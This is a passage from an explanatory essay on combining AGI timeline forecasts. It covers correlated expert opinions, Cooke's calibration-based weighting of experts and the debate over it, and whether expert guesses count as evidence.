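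AI forecasters share many influences. Patel and the AI Futures Project both relied on data from METR's report on Anthropic when they revised their forecasts within two weeks of its publication. Forecasters also help each other. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on his essay, and Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra for feedback on their review of AGI forecasting. Sarma and colleagues also disclose that language models drafted most of the review, while researchers directed, checked and revised the work. Those models had presumably learned from many of the same published forecasts.

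Shared news has a similar effect. 80,000 Hours describes short timelines becoming popular around the start of 2025, skepticism later that year, and a rush of predictions in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion was imminent. AI kept improving throughout, so the swing toward skepticism and back looks partly like a shared mood, though independent judges would also move together if the facts changed enough.

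The correlation isn't close to 1, though. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

Because the effective number stops growing so soon, adding a different kind of expert helps more than adding another of the same kind. At r = 0.3, adding a second thousand AI researchers to the first raises the effective number by less than 0.01. Adding ten economists whose errors were unrelated to the researchers' would raise it from 3.3 to about 6, if the two groups were weighted suitably. In practice, economists read about METR's report too, so the gain would be smaller.

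A group's small size is also a poor reason to dismiss its view. The journalist Dylan Matthews dismissed worries about AI in 2015. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he says that much of his skepticism came from seeing how small a community took them seriously, and that he was wrong.

### Weighting experts by their test results

So far every expert has counted equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that instead weights experts by how well they answer test questions. He distinguishes this from a census, which only records the range of opinion in a field, as ESPAI does.

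Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for perhaps ten quantities whose true values the organizers know or will soon learn. For a calibrated expert, about 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would stray at least this far from those shares by chance. A second score measures how informative the expert is, mostly by how narrow their ranges are. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff.

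Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first, one true value falls below the expert's range, four fall in each middle part and one falls above, which gives a calibration score of about 0.83. The second gives narrower ranges, with three true values below, two in each middle part and three above, and scores about 0.002. Even if the second expert is three times as informative, the first gets roughly 150 times as much weight. Because of differences like this, one or two experts often get most of the weight.

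Researchers have used the method in dozens of studies, on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanoes, but they disagree about how much it improves on equal weights. Early comparisons favored it partly because researchers judged the combined forecasts on the same questions they had used to set the weights. Robert Clemen objected to this in 2008. He left out one question at a time, set the weights using the rest, tested the combined forecast on the omitted question, and found no reliable advantage over equal weights. Cooke replied that the test was biased, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the forecast tested on that question.

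In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tried a fairer test on 33 newer studies, setting the weights with 80% of the questions and checking them on the rest. Cooke's weights scored better overall than equal weights in 26 of the 33. Their forecasts were about twice as informative but somewhat less well calibrated. That is an improvement for someone who needs a narrow range, but it is less attractive for AI timelines, where overconfidence may be the greater danger.

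Finding suitable test questions about AI is even harder. Organizers could ask experts to predict next year's benchmark scores, but these tend to rise and fall together. Ten such questions may provide only as much information as three or four independent ones, yet Cooke's calibration score treats all ten as independent. Organizers could also ask about the past, such as how much computing power a company used to train an older model. That would test whether experts know the limits of their knowledge, but not whether they can forecast.

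It is also unclear whether success on short-term questions carries over to forecasting AGI. In both the XPT and the AI Digest survey, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had little relation to their long-term views, so these results give no reason to expect that weighting forecasters by that accuracy would move the combined date in a particular direction. The date could still change a lot if one or two people received most of the weight, depending on who they were.

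### Are guesses evidence at all?

A more basic objection is that AI experts have no validated model of how AI will develop, so their dates are guesses, and guesses aren't evidence. In Morris's terms, the objection is that the likelihood ratio is 1, because experts would say the same things whether or not AGI were near.

That could be true, but the lack of a model doesn't establish it. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse without being able to explain why. The hunch is evidence if nurses have it more often about patients who do get worse than about those who don't. Whether AI experts' hunches are also evidence depends on their record, and they have at least been more accurate than the public on shorter-term questions. They have no record on AGI itself, which is a good reason to keep the ratio close to 1, but not exactly 1.

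AI Impacts replies that policy is already based on guesses, often unstated ones. It adds that even unreliable survey answers can correct a false belief about researchers. People used to say that nobody working in AI worried about human extinction, and the survey disproved this, whether or not the worry is justified.

The point about policy shows that an official needs some forecast, but not that the experts' forecast is the best one available, or how far the official should move toward it. A trend or a base rate could also replace the official's hunch, and individual XPT participants failed to beat simple rules of that kind. And some decisions hardly depend on the date, because the measure is worth taking whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2048.

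AI Impacts says that the right response to the forecasts is often urgent, more dedicated analysis of the issues they raise, rather than action based on the exact numbers. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) similarly argues that asking experts makes sense only when the best research still leaves too little knowledge for a timely decision, not as a cheap substitute for research.

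The date of AGI meets that condition, but some of the questions it depends on don't. For example, METR's work at Anthropic gave outsiders an estimate of the company's speed-up, which they had previously had to guess.
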